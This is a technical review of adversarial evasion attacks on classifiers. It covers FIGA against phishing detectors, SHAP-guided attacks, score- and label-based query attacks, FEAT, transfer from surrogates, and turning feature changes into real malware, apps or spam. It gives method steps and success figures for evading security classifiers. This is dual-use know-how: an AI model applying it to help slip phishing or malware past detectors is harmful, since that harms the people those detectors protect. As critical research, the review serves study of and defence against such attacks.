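For example, suppose an input has the scaled features x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), with n = 2 and ε = 0.3. The features add up to 2.0, so each step is (0.3 / 2) × 2.0 = 0.3. If features 2 and 3 rank highest and both are larger on legitimate pages, feature 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Feature 3 would rise to 1.2, but the attack caps it at 1. The result is (0.2, 0.8, 1, 0.4).

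Before clipping, the n steps add up to ε × Σxᵢ, so ε sets an L1 budget proportional to the size of the input. The example allows a total change of 0.6 and uses 0.4 of it. The attack divides this budget by n, so changing more features makes each step smaller, and rounding cancels small steps in yes-or-no features.

### FIGA's results on feature vectors

Between January 2019 and March 2020, Gressel and colleagues collected 138,473 phishing pages from PhishTank, a site where people verify reported phishing links, and 210,266 legitimate pages from a list of popular websites. They extracted 52 features from each page's address and HTML, trained six models on 80% of the pages and validated them on the rest.

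For each model, they tried every n from 1 to 52, five ranking methods and 50 values of ε up to 4.0, a total of 13,000 combinations. The table shows each model's most successful combination on feature vectors, where the attack could change any feature. It also shows the success rate on real pages, which the next subsection covers. Three of the models use decision trees: a single tree, a random forest (which combines many independently trained trees) and XGBoost (which trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones).

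| Model | Success on feature vectors | n | ε | Success on real pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 6 | 0.246 | 1.36% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 100% | 7 | 0.57 | 12.69% |
| FastAI neural network | 100% | 49 | 0.491 | 21.09% |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 25 | 4.0 | 24.0% |
| XGBoost | 99.5% | 20 | 4.0 | 8.49% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 21 | 4.0 | 10.72% |

The success rate here is the fall in recall divided by the original recall, where recall is the share of phishing pages that the model catches. For example, the random forest caught 97.5% of phishing pages before the attack and 3.7% afterwards, so the attack's success rate was 96.2%. Pages that the model missed before the attack therefore don't count as successes.

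The abstract reports an average success rate of 94% across this dataset and four others. The best results in the tables average about 99% for the six models above. These are best cases, because Gressel and colleagues picked each combination after seeing how it performed against the model. An attacker who can't test her settings on the target would have to guess them or tune them on a surrogate.

The attack succeeded against logistic regression, a linear classifier, at ε = 0.246, but the tree-based models required ε = 4.0, the largest value in the search. This is likely because a tree's score changes only at its thresholds. With ε = 4.0 and n = 20, each step is 0.2 × Σxᵢ, so if a page's scaled features add up to 5, the attack moves all 20 features to one end of their range.

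The gap between trees and other models varied by dataset. On Adult, a set of census records, the best attacks used ε = 0.736 against the random forest and 1.144 against logistic regression. On a set of web addresses, the values were 2.123 and 2.449, although the attack on the random forest succeeded only 93.8% of the time.

Of the three settings, only ε was consistently related to success. Attackers could evade the non-tree models by changing a single feature, while attacks on tree models worked best with about 15 to 30 features. The attacks on tree models sometimes got worse when n increased, possibly because a larger n makes each step smaller.

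The ranking method mattered little. All five methods did equally well against the non-tree models, while recursive elimination and Gini impurity did best against trees. But the comparison used each ranking's best result over every n, including n = 52, where the attack changes all 52 features and their order makes no difference. Comparing the rankings at a small, fixed n would better test whether the ranking helps.

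### FIGA's results on real web pages

Gressel and colleagues then generated 10,000 altered phishing pages. They allowed only HTML additions that left the page's appearance unchanged, which limited them to eight of the 52 features. They opened 100 of the pages by hand to check that they loaded and looked the same. Because adding one element can affect several features, they extracted all the features again from the finished pages before testing the models.

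The abstract gives an average success rate of 13.05% for these pages, but the introduction gives 52%. The six rates in the results table average 13.06%, so the abstract is right apart from rounding. No table supports the 52% figure.

The models also ranked differently on real pages than on feature vectors. Logistic regression was the easiest model to evade on feature vectors but the hardest on real pages, where its recall fell only from 87.4% to 86.2%. The single decision tree, which needed the largest ε on feature vectors, was the easiest to evade on real pages. How easy a model is to evade therefore depends heavily on which features the attacker can change. Gressel and colleagues expect that an attacker who also altered addresses or removed parts of pages would do better, but they did not test this.

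### Attacks guided by SHAP values

Three later attacks use SHAP values instead of a single ranking for the whole dataset. They differ in what the attacker can see and in how they limit the changes, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

In *MISLEAD*, Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can only query the target for predictions. The attacker calculates SHAP values for many samples, sorts each feature's values into low, medium and high, and records whether each level usually counts for or against each class. In the Iris dataset of flower measurements from three species, small petals count towards one species and large petals towards another. To change the prediction from the first to the second, the attacker increases petal length and width. Sepal length was neutral for all three species.

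This gives MISLEAD the direction for each feature, which a plain importance ranking lacks. A binary search then finds the smallest ε that works, where ε limits the change to features scaled between 0 and 1. The search normally stops at 0.5, half of a feature's range. The table shows the share of attacked samples that evaded each model on records from a bank's marketing campaign:

| Model | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
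|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear support vector machine | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| XGBoost | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| RBF support vector machine | 58% | 96% | 97% |

Khazanchi and colleagues also compared MISLEAD with two gradient attacks on a support vector machine trained on Iris. At ε = 0.4, untargeted MISLEAD evaded the model on every sample, PGD on 79% and FGM, a one-step gradient attack, on 78%. However, the PGD results look too weak, because PGD is normally stronger than FGM, yet in a targeted test at ε = 0.2 it succeeded on 22% of samples and FGM on 58%. The dataset is also tiny, with 150 flowers and four features.

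*XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) assumes that the attacker receives an explanation with each prediction, as some services provide to make their models more transparent. The attacker searches images of another class for a "golden sample", the image containing the pixel with the highest importance score for that class. The attack then replaces the K most important pixels of the original image with the K most important pixels of the golden sample. The number of queries per image does not depend on K.

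K is an L0 budget that limits how many pixels the attack changes, but the attack also multiplies the removed and inserted pixel values by two factors, α and β. The formula does not bring the results back into the valid brightness range. On CIFAR-10, replacing one pixel without amplification changed the label of 10.30% of images. Success reached 79.62% only with factors of up to 100. Changing 90 pixels with α = 1 and β = 3 raised it to 96.01%. Amplification also makes the attack easier to detect. With one pixel and α = 1, the Beatrix defence flagged 8.68% of altered images at β = 10 and 49.26% at β = 100.

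Vu and colleagues report attacking only images that the network had classified correctly, 9,806 of them on CIFAR-10. But the network's reported accuracy of 82% would leave only about 8,200 of the 10,000 test images, so it is unclear how many images the success rates are based on.

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, let the attacker see only the predicted label. Their attack gives priority to features with large SHAP values, changes them until the label flips, and then moves the input as far back towards the original as it can while keeping the wrong label. In tests with eight models and five datasets, the success rate was between 95.37% and 100%. Each attack used a step size of 0.1 and at most 10 iterations, but the results don't include a limit on the changes in any norm or figures for their size. If the features were scaled to between 0 and 1, ten steps could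 move one of them across its whole range.

Some of the models were also inaccurate before any attack. Without training for the task, the language model RoBERTa correctly predicted whether a passenger survived for only 29.63% of passengers in the Titanic dataset. A success rate of 100% against such a model means little unless it excludes inputs the model already misclassified, and Kazoom and colleagues don't say whether it does. The iteration counts also leave out the computation needed for SHAP, which has to run a model on many altered copies of each input.

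| Attack | What the attacker has | Limit on the change | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGA | Features, their ranges and class averages | n features; total change of ε × Σxᵢ, with ε up to 4.0 | 100% on vectors, 24% on real pages |
| MISLEAD | Predictions | ε, normally up to 0.5 of a feature's range | 100% |
| XSub | Predictions and explanations | K pixels, with no limit on their values | 96.01% on CIFAR-10 |
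| Boundary on the Table | Labels | At most 10 iterations with a step size of 0.1; no norm budget | 100% |

Mismatched limits also affect comparisons within a paper. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) reports 73% misclassification for a SHAP-guided attack and 52% for FGSM. But it sets the limit, ε, to 50 for the first and 0.2 for the second, in different units, so the figures don't show which attack causes more misclassification for a change of the same size.

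### Are important features the best ones to change?

All four attacks in the table assume that the most important features are the best ones to change, but other researchers disagree. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) lists some attacks on tabular data that seek out important features and others that avoid them to make the changes less noticeable.

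A feature's importance can also differ from the effect of changing it. In a linear model, a SHAP value gives the effect of resetting a feature to its average. In the toy filter, "free" has a SHAP value of 4, and cutting it from three uses to the average of one lowers the score by 4. Deleting only one "free" lowers the score by 2, while deleting "prize", which has a SHAP value of 1.5, lowers it by 3. This is a counterexample to the argument by Kazoom and colleagues that changing the feature with the largest SHAP value would alter the model's output most. A SHAP ranking is therefore more useful to an attacker who replaces whole values under an L0 budget than to one who takes small steps.

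An attacker also can't tell from the sign of a SHAP value whether to increase or decrease a feature. In the example, "free" and "report" both have positive values, but the spammer has to delete "free" and add "report". Kazoom and colleagues propose moving the top feature in the direction of its sign, which here would mean adding "free" more times and raising the spam score. Their full attack also checks candidate changes against the model's labels, so it can reject a change that doesn't help.

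A ranking from a surrogate may also be wrong for the target. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no importance ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. If two features contain nearly the same information and a model happens to use the first early in training, the second has little left to add and gets a low score. Another model trained on the same data may do the reverse. For gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two scores, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, one feature appears about five times as important as the other, although they are equally informative.

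In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. If the attacker's surrogate relies on one of two equally important features and the target relies on the other, changing only the top-ranked feature may do nothing. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models cuts the rate of ranking reversals to below 1%. Equally important features then tie, so the attacker knows to change both.

Amich and Eshete examined what each change contributes to a successful attack. They attacked eight models, seven that detect malware and one that classifies handwritten digits. They added features to malware samples until the label changed, and added random noise to the background of digits, without using importance scores. Afterwards, they used LIME or SHAP to check whether each changed feature pushed the model away from the correct label. They called a sample highly correlated if more than half of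 its changes did so.

On average, 45% of the adversarial samples per model fell short of that, and 36% of the changes pushed the model towards the correct label. The share of highly correlated samples varied widely. It was about 96% on EMBER, a malware dataset with features taken from the files themselves, and between 33% and 67%, depending on the model, on a dataset that records what programs do when they run. The denominator is again unclear, because the published figures can't follow the stated definition. That definition divides by all altered samples, including those that failed to evade the model, but one EMBER model had a rate of 95.03% although only about 44% of its altered samples were misclassified.

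An attack can therefore succeed even when many of its changes are useless or harmful to it. These results don't show that important features are bad ones to change, because the attack had not chosen features by importance. In a second, more relevant experiment, Amich and Eshete reran the attacks but changed only features that, according to LIME or SHAP, supported the correct label. The models' average accuracy under attack fell from about 21% to 8%, and four of the five models on the program-behaviour dataset no longer classified any sample correctly.

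This suggests that explanations can improve an attack, but it tests direction more than importance, because the guided attack treated every feature that supported the correct label as a candidate, however small its score. Amich and Eshete also don't report whether the two versions changed the same number of features. The explanations were not always reliable either. For the random forest, 51% of the guided changes appeared to support the correct label when LIME scored the altered samples, although the attack had chosen them to oppose it.

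To test the value of a ranking, researchers would have to compare attacks on the top-ranked features with attacks on randomly chosen ones, keeping the number of features, the directions and the step size the same. None of the papers on FIGA, MISLEAD, XSub or Boundary on the Table reports such a comparison. Amich and Eshete's unguided attack comes closest. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses random noise of equal size as a control, but for an attack that optimises its changes without an importance ranking.

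There are also theoretical reasons to want such a test. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, even for moderately complex types of model. The scores can still be useful, but a high SHAP value doesn't guarantee that changing the feature will have the effect the attacker wants. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for a clearly defined task, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. An attacker with access to the target can do this by changing a feature, querying the model and keeping the change only if it helps.

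## Attacks that rely on queries or a substitute model

An attacker with zero knowledge learns more from each query if the model returns a score for every class than if it returns only a label. If she can't query the target, or wants to avoid sending thousands of queries, she can attack a substitute model instead and hope that the altered input also evades the target.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

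With access to scores, an attacker can measure the slope along a feature by finite differences. She raises the feature by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two scores:

slope along feature i ≈ (g(x + h eᵢ) − g(x − h eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is a change of 1 in feature i alone. The toy spam filter gives the message with one "prize" and three uses of "free" a score of 8. With four uses of "free" the score is 10, and with two it is 6, so the slope is (10 − 6) / 2 = 2, which is the weight of "free".

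Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *ZOO* that Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs, takes 268,203 input values. One full gradient would therefore need 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

The ZOO attack estimates slopes with respect to only 128 randomly chosen values at each step and changes only those. On large images, it also optimizes a coarse 32 × 32 pixel perturbation and enlarges it to fit, which leaves 3,072 values to set. For difficult images, it gradually refines the grid and samples more values from the regions that have changed most so far.

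ZOO minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective, but uses the log output probabilities instead of the logits. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the untargeted version succeeded every time, with perturbations slightly larger than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.20 against 0.18 in L2 on CIFAR-10). On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 correctly classified photographs, using up to 384,000 queries each, but the perturbations were about three times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's.

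In one harder test, the attack had to make the classifier label a photograph of a bagel "grand piano". It first succeeded after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the preference for regions that had already changed, it took 17,403 steps, and without the gradual refinement it failed.

### Searching at random

Random search does without the gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if it reduces the true class's lead over the other classes. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use this method for dense perturbations. The L∞ version works as follows:

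1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which moves its colour values up or down by the full budget ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, move all its pixels to the upper or the lower limit of the budget.
3. Keep the new square if it reduces the true class's lead.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

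Square-shaped changes are effective because image networks apply small filters to neighbouring pixels. On the ResNet-50 network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how image classifiers usually work, even if she knows nothing about the one she is attacking.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applies random search to sparse attacks. The attack picks k pixels at random and sets each of their colour channels to its maximum or minimum. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for new ones, swapping fewer as the search goes on. The table shows results for both attacks on two ImageNet networks, with at most 10,000 queries per image. Success rates are calculated only over images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

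| Attack and budget | ResNet-50: success | Mean queries | Median queries | VGG-16: success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, L∞ of 0.05 | 100% | 73 | 11 | 100% | 31 | 1 |
| Square Attack, L2 of 5 | 99.3% | 616 | 170 | 99.2% | 377 | 109 |
| Sparse-RS, 50 pixels | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Sparse-RS, 150 pixels | 100% | 359 | 49 | 100% | 171 | 25 |

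The query counts for the Square Attack cover only successful attacks, while those for Sparse-RS also include failures, which use all 10,000 queries. Counting only successes lowers the average for an attack that fails on difficult images. On Inception-v3 with an L2 budget, the Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and another attack, SimBA, averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and the Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where these two and a third attack all succeeded, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

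It may seem surprising that random search can find 50 useful pixels among 50,176 in a few hundred queries. Croce and colleagues offer a partial explanation, using a linear model with d yes-or-no features. An attacker who knows the weights changes the k features that help most. If she doesn't know them, she can measure every weight, which takes about d queries. Alternatively, she can swap features at random until all k belong to the m most useful ones. The expected number of queries for this is

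(d − k) × k × Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)), with i running from 0 to k − 1

For an ImageNet picture with d = 150,528 values and k = 50, random search would take about 12 million queries to find exactly the best 50 features, far more than measuring every weight. Random search is efficient only because the attacker doesn't need the best solution. If any 50 of the best 5,000 features are good enough, fewer than 9,000 queries suffice.

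Random search can beat attacks that use the gradient. With 50 pixels changed by Sparse-RS, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of test images, including those it already got wrong, compared with 87.0% for PGD₀, which had full access to the network. In a targeted test with 150 single colour values on ResNet-50, however, a gradient attack called PDPGD succeeded on 94.2% of images and Sparse-RS on 80.0%.

Random search also works where a network's gradient is misleading. On an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that PGD with an L2 budget of 2.5 left 36.0% of images correctly classified after 100 restarts, while the Square Attack left 2.4%.

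### Attacks that see only the label

If the model returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, and labels are informative only near the decision boundary. The toy message with a score of 8 stays blocked whichever single word the spammer adds or removes. The filter also blocks a message with one "free" and one "meeting", which scores exactly 0, but the spammer can get it delivered by adding another "meeting", though not by adding a "prize".

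The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues published in 2018, starts from an input that the model already mislabels, such as the original image with heavy noise added. It then tries random steps that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps those that preserve the wrong label. Rejected steps use queries without advancing the search.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes to estimate a direction. Each round has three stages:

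1. Search between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image lies almost on the boundary.
2. Send many slightly different random variations of this image. Average the variations, counting those with the wrong label as positive and those with the right label as negative. The result approximates the direction of the gradient.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the model still gives the wrong label.

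The first round uses 100 variations, and later rounds use more. The table shows the median L2 size of the perturbation after a given number of queries, for images the networks had classified correctly.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
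| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A rough comparison suggests that attacks need fewer queries when they can use the classifier's scores. The Square Attack, which uses scores, evaded a ResNet-50 within an L2 budget of 5 after a median of 170 queries. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, had a median perturbation of 9.75 on a ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, so most images needed more than 1,000 queries to come within the same budget.

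The number of queries also determines how practical an attack is. According to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes, while ZOO's 384,000 take about three and a half hours. A service can also block users who send many similar inputs in a short time.

### FEAT and categorical features

Categorical features have values with no natural order, such as the type of an entry in a security log. An attacker can't raise such a feature slightly and has to replace one value with another. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. One dataset of network-attack reports has 20 log entries per report and 1,103 possible replacements for each, so there are about 25 quintillion ways to replace five entries.

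Bao, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs*, designed an attack called FEAT for such data. It combines two techniques. Orthogonal matching pursuit builds a solution piece by piece, each time ranking the candidates by how much they promise to add. A multi-armed bandit search takes its name from a gambler who must decide which slot machines to play before knowing which pay best. In FEAT, each feature is a machine, and the reward is the highest confidence in a wrong class minus the original confidence in the true class. The attack works as follows:

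1. Treat every possible value of every feature as a switch that can take any position between 0 and 1, and compute the gradient with respect to the switches.
2. Shortlist the L features with the largest gradients.
3. Try changing each shortlisted feature once and record the reward.
4. For several rounds, change the feature with the highest upper confidence bound and update its record.
5. Compute the gradient again and make a new shortlist, until the attack succeeds or reaches its budget.

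The upper confidence bound of a feature is

average reward + √(α × variance × log t / n) + log t / n

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the attack has tried this feature, and the variance is that of its rewards. The last two terms favour features that the attack has rarely tried, and α controls how strongly. Bandit theory assumes that rewards stay stable, but here they shift as other features change. FEAT restarts the bandit search with each new shortlist to limit this problem, although Bao and colleagues have no proof that this is enough.

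FEAT uses gradients, so it requires perfect knowledge as well as queries. A variant, FEAT-B, picks its shortlist at random and needs only scores. The table compares both with a greedy search that also needs only scores but tests each candidate feature together with every subset of the features already changed. The budget is the number of features the attack may change, and the success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack succeeds.

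| Data | Budget | Greedy search | FEAT-B | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant and shop reviews (Yelp) | 6 | 97%, 24,000 queries | 90%, 2,057 | 97%, 887 |
| Network-attack reports | 5 | 80%, 37,000 | 74%, 2,500 | 92%, 111 |
| Windows malware | 14 | 88%, 213,256 | 87%, 9,959 | 91%, 5,923 |
| Health records | 6 | 84%, 58,000 | 94%, 7,108 | 94%, 20 |

The gap between FEAT and FEAT-B suggests how much a good ranking of features helps. FEAT's success was 0 to 18 percentage points higher, and it cut the number of queries by a factor of 1.7 to 355. The ranking may not explain the whole gap, because FEAT also renews its shortlist during the attack, while the published complexity formula suggests that FEAT-B draws one only once. The ranking also comes from the target's own gradient, so the result doesn't show that a ranking from SHAP or a surrogate model would help as much.

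### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack transfers if an input that the attacker altered to evade one model also evades another. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the conditions for this from a linear approximation. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker moves the input by ε along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

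ε × ‖∇L‖ × cos θ

where ∇L is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack therefore transfers well if the target's loss has a steep slope and the two gradients point in similar directions, as they often do when models learn the same task from similar data.

The linear classifier with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and a score of 2 shows what an imperfect surrogate costs. Suppose that the attacker's surrogate has the weights (3, 4, 1, 1), so it ranks the top two features in the wrong order. The cosine is still 0.90. The table shows how large a change she needs to bring the target's score to zero:

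| Norm | Using the target's weights | Using the surrogate's weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 0.426 | 0.472 |
| L∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under L1, the attacker changes only feature 2, which has half the weight of feature 1 in the target, so she has to make twice as large a change. Under L∞, she needs only the signs of the weights, all of which are correct in the surrogate. In this example, ranking the features wrongly hinders the sparser attack more.

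Demontis and colleagues identify a third factor: how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data. A complex surrogate's loss can have many small dips and peaks that depend on its training set. An attack may stop at one of these peaks, where the target's loss is not especially high. Like Biggio and colleagues, Demontis and colleagues use the whole budget to gain extra margin.

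They tested this on images of the digits 8 and 9, using 5,900 images to train the target and 5,900 different ones for the surrogate. The attacker knew the features but not the learning algorithm or the training data, and sent no queries. For each learning algorithm, they compared a complex model with a simpler, more strongly regularised one (training penalised large weights or otherwise limited the model). The simpler models were harder to evade as targets and, on average, more effective as surrogates. Attacks built on simple surrogates transferred about equally well when those surrogates were trained on only 20% of the surrogate data.

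The main findings also held on Drebin, a collection of Android apps, where the attack could add up to 30 features to each malicious app. Random forests were much more robust on Drebin than on digits, where small L2 perturbations evaded them easily. One tree, for example, labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A dense attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross a threshold in most trees. The sparse attack on Drebin changed too few features to affect all the trees.

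Transferring attacks from a surrogate model takes little computation but can be unreliable. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, attacks made on a surrogate evaded the MNIST network in 33% to 41% of untargeted attempts and 7% to 27% of targeted ones, while ZOO succeeded in 100% and 98.9%, respectively. The surrogate had the same structure as the target, but its training started from only 150 images, so a better surrogate might have narrowed the gap.

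### Knowing features and being able to change them

Demontis and colleagues list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In their surrogate attacks, the attacker always knows the features. This assumption is reasonable for images, because the features are the pixels, but the designer of a malware detector can keep its features secret.

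In 2014, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov studied how an attacker's knowledge affects attacks on PDFrate, an online service that used a random forest to detect malicious PDFs. In the most restricted scenario, the attacker knew only the features. In the others, she also knew the training data, details of the classifier, or both. Even simple attacks substantially lowered PDFrate's scores and detection accuracy. Because the attacker knew the features in every scenario, the study measures only how much the additional knowledge helped.

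In 2018, Octavian Suciu and colleagues proposed a framework called FAIL, which rates an attacker separately on her knowledge of the features, the learning algorithm and the training instances, and on her "leverage", meaning the features she can change. A lack of knowledge can limit an attack in the same way as a lack of leverage. The spammer who can only add words needs five uses of "report" or nine of "meeting" to evade the filter. She has to use "meeting" if she doesn't know that the filter counts "report", or if she knows but can't use that word in her message.

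Queries can make up for missing knowledge. The spammer can send messages with and without "report" and see which arrive, but no number of queries will let her use a word that her message can't contain. Hiding the features therefore gives less protection if attackers can query the model freely.

### Comparing a surrogate attack with random noise

Some models fail even when the changes to their input are random, so a high success rate doesn't prove that an attacker chose her changes well. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* measures how much of a surrogate attack's success comes from the direction of its changes. The targets are XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which receive labelled rows together with the row to classify and need no training for each task. All three classify network traffic from the CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT datasets as benign or malicious.

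For each target, the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate its output probabilities. This surrogate agreed with the target on about 98–99% of unaltered rows. They ran a version of PGD on the surrogate for 50 steps and tested the altered rows on the target. As a control, they added random noise between −ε and ε to each feature of the same rows. The budget ε is measured in standard deviations of each feature. The success rates for the attack and the noise count only rows that the target had classified correctly. The gap is the attack's success rate minus the noise's, averaged over five trials.

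| Target | Gap on CIC-IDS2017 | Gap on N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 at ε = 0.20 (largest) | 0.543 at ε = 0.30 (largest) |
| XGBoost | 0.385 at ε = 0.30 (largest) | 0.520 at ε = 0.10 (largest) |
| TabICL | 0.351 at ε = 0.05; 0.006 at ε = 0.50 | 0.001 at ε = 0.05; 0.514 at ε = 0.50 |

On CIC-IDS2017, noise alone evaded TabICL almost as often as the attack did at the larger budgets. Nearly any change of that size would have worked, but without the noise control, the attack's high success rate would look like evidence that it chose features well. The control also matters when the attack clearly beats noise. At ε = 0.50 on N-BaIoT, the attack evaded XGBoost on 64.7% of rows, but noise did so on 26.1%.

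Even this control probably somewhat overstates the value of the attack's direction. Uniform noise between −ε and ε changes each feature by only ε/2 on average, while PGD tends to change features by the full ε. Moving every feature by the full ε in a random direction would be a stricter test. The Square Attack's initial stripes do something similar on images, and on VGG-16 they alone evaded the network in at least half of the successful attacks.

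The attack could also change every feature independently, although the features of a real network connection depend on one another. The results therefore show that the models are vulnerable to direct changes in feature values, but not that an attacker could generate traffic with those values.

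## Whether the change can be made to the real object

An attacker who finds a feature vector that evades a classifier still needs a real message, file or network connection that produces that vector. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the objects. An attack can succeed much less often on real objects than on feature vectors, as FIGA did on real web pages.

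### From a vector back to an object

A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its vector, x = φ(z). A feature-space attack gives the attacker a new vector, x + δ, and she must then find an object that maps to it. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and it usually has no exact solution. Many messages share the toy filter's vector (1, 0, 0, 4), because the filter ignores word order and words that aren't among its features. A vector that requires "free" to appear 0.6 times matches no message.

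How hard it is to change the real object depends on how its features are computed. In an image the features are the pixels, so the new vector is practically the new object. If a deep network computes its own features from the pixels, the attacker can follow the gradient back through that computation to the input. In software, the features usually aren't the object itself, and the attacker usually can't follow a gradient back to it. For example, an Android app either requests a permission or doesn't, with no values in between. The attacker has to search for edits to the app, either by trying random ones and learning from the results or by picking ones that should move the features roughly along the gradient.

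### Which features the attacker can move

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of rule to describe which vectors are possible:

- Immutability: the attacker can't change the feature at all.
- Boundaries: the feature has a smallest and a largest value.
- Type: the feature takes only whole numbers, for example, or only certain categories.
- Relationships: some features determine or limit others. In network traffic, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection.

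One-way features, which are easy to increase and hard to decrease, fall under the second rule, with the original value as the lower boundary. The keyword counts in Biggio and colleagues' malicious PDFs are an example. Such limits affect which features the attacker chooses. "Prize" has the largest weight in the toy filter, but a spammer who can only add words has no use for it, because adding it raises the score.

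Relationships between features can prevent an attacker from changing only one. For example, changing the total number of bytes also requires changing the number of connections or the bytes per connection, so the attacker must change at least two features. Simonetto and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks on tabular data, including FIGA and FEAT, and found only two that took such relationships into account, both from their own group.

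### Side-effect features

A valid vector may still have no matching object. Pierazzi and colleagues list four further conditions, which apply to the object itself:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain edits, such as additions.
- Preserved semantics: the object must still do its job. Since software can't in general prove that two programs behave identically, the attacker checks this with tests.
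- Plausibility: the object must look normal to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive steps that come before the classifier, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Meeting these conditions often alters features that the attacker didn't mean to touch, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose the spammer has to put each added word into a natural sentence. "Please read the report before our meeting" adds one "report" and one "meeting", and the toy score falls by 3 instead of 2. "Download the free report" also adds a "free", and the score stays where it was. In general the attacker ends up with

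φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

where T is the sequence of edits, δ* is the perturbation she planned and η contains the side effects. For software she usually can't calculate η in advance, and the same edit may have different side effects in two different programs.

If δ* already gives the lowest score that the feature-space rules allow, η can only leave the score unchanged or raise it. η may push the object back across the decision boundary if δ* barely crosses it, so an attacker who plans to build a real object has another reason to seek a large margin.

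Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a real attack to exist. An attacker can turn an object into one that evades the classifier only if some perturbation that obeys the feature-space rules also evades it. If such a perturbation exists and the attacker also knows edits that produce every permitted perturbation exactly, then a real attack exists. Images come close to meeting this second requirement, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

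Defenders can rule out real attacks by showing that no permitted perturbation evades the classifier, but only if the rules permit every vector that a real edit can produce. A small norm budget can exclude some of these vectors, because a program's author can add a lot of code that does nothing, which makes the perturbation large without affecting what the program does.

Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018 in their experiments. Their attack only added code from benign apps, so that the malware kept working. It evaded a linear classifier called DREBIN and a hardened version whose more evenly distributed weights force an attacker to change more features. Generating an altered app took a few minutes on average.

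### Attacks that follow the rules as they search

An attack can take the feature-space rules into account while it optimises. Simonetto and colleagues adapted PGD for this purpose. Their version, CAPGD, maximises

loss(x) − Σ penalty(x, rule)

where each penalty is zero if x obeys the rule and grows as x moves further from obeying it. After every step, a repair operation recalculates the features that others determine. CAPGD also halves its step size when progress stalls, and it starts once from the original input and once from a random point nearby.

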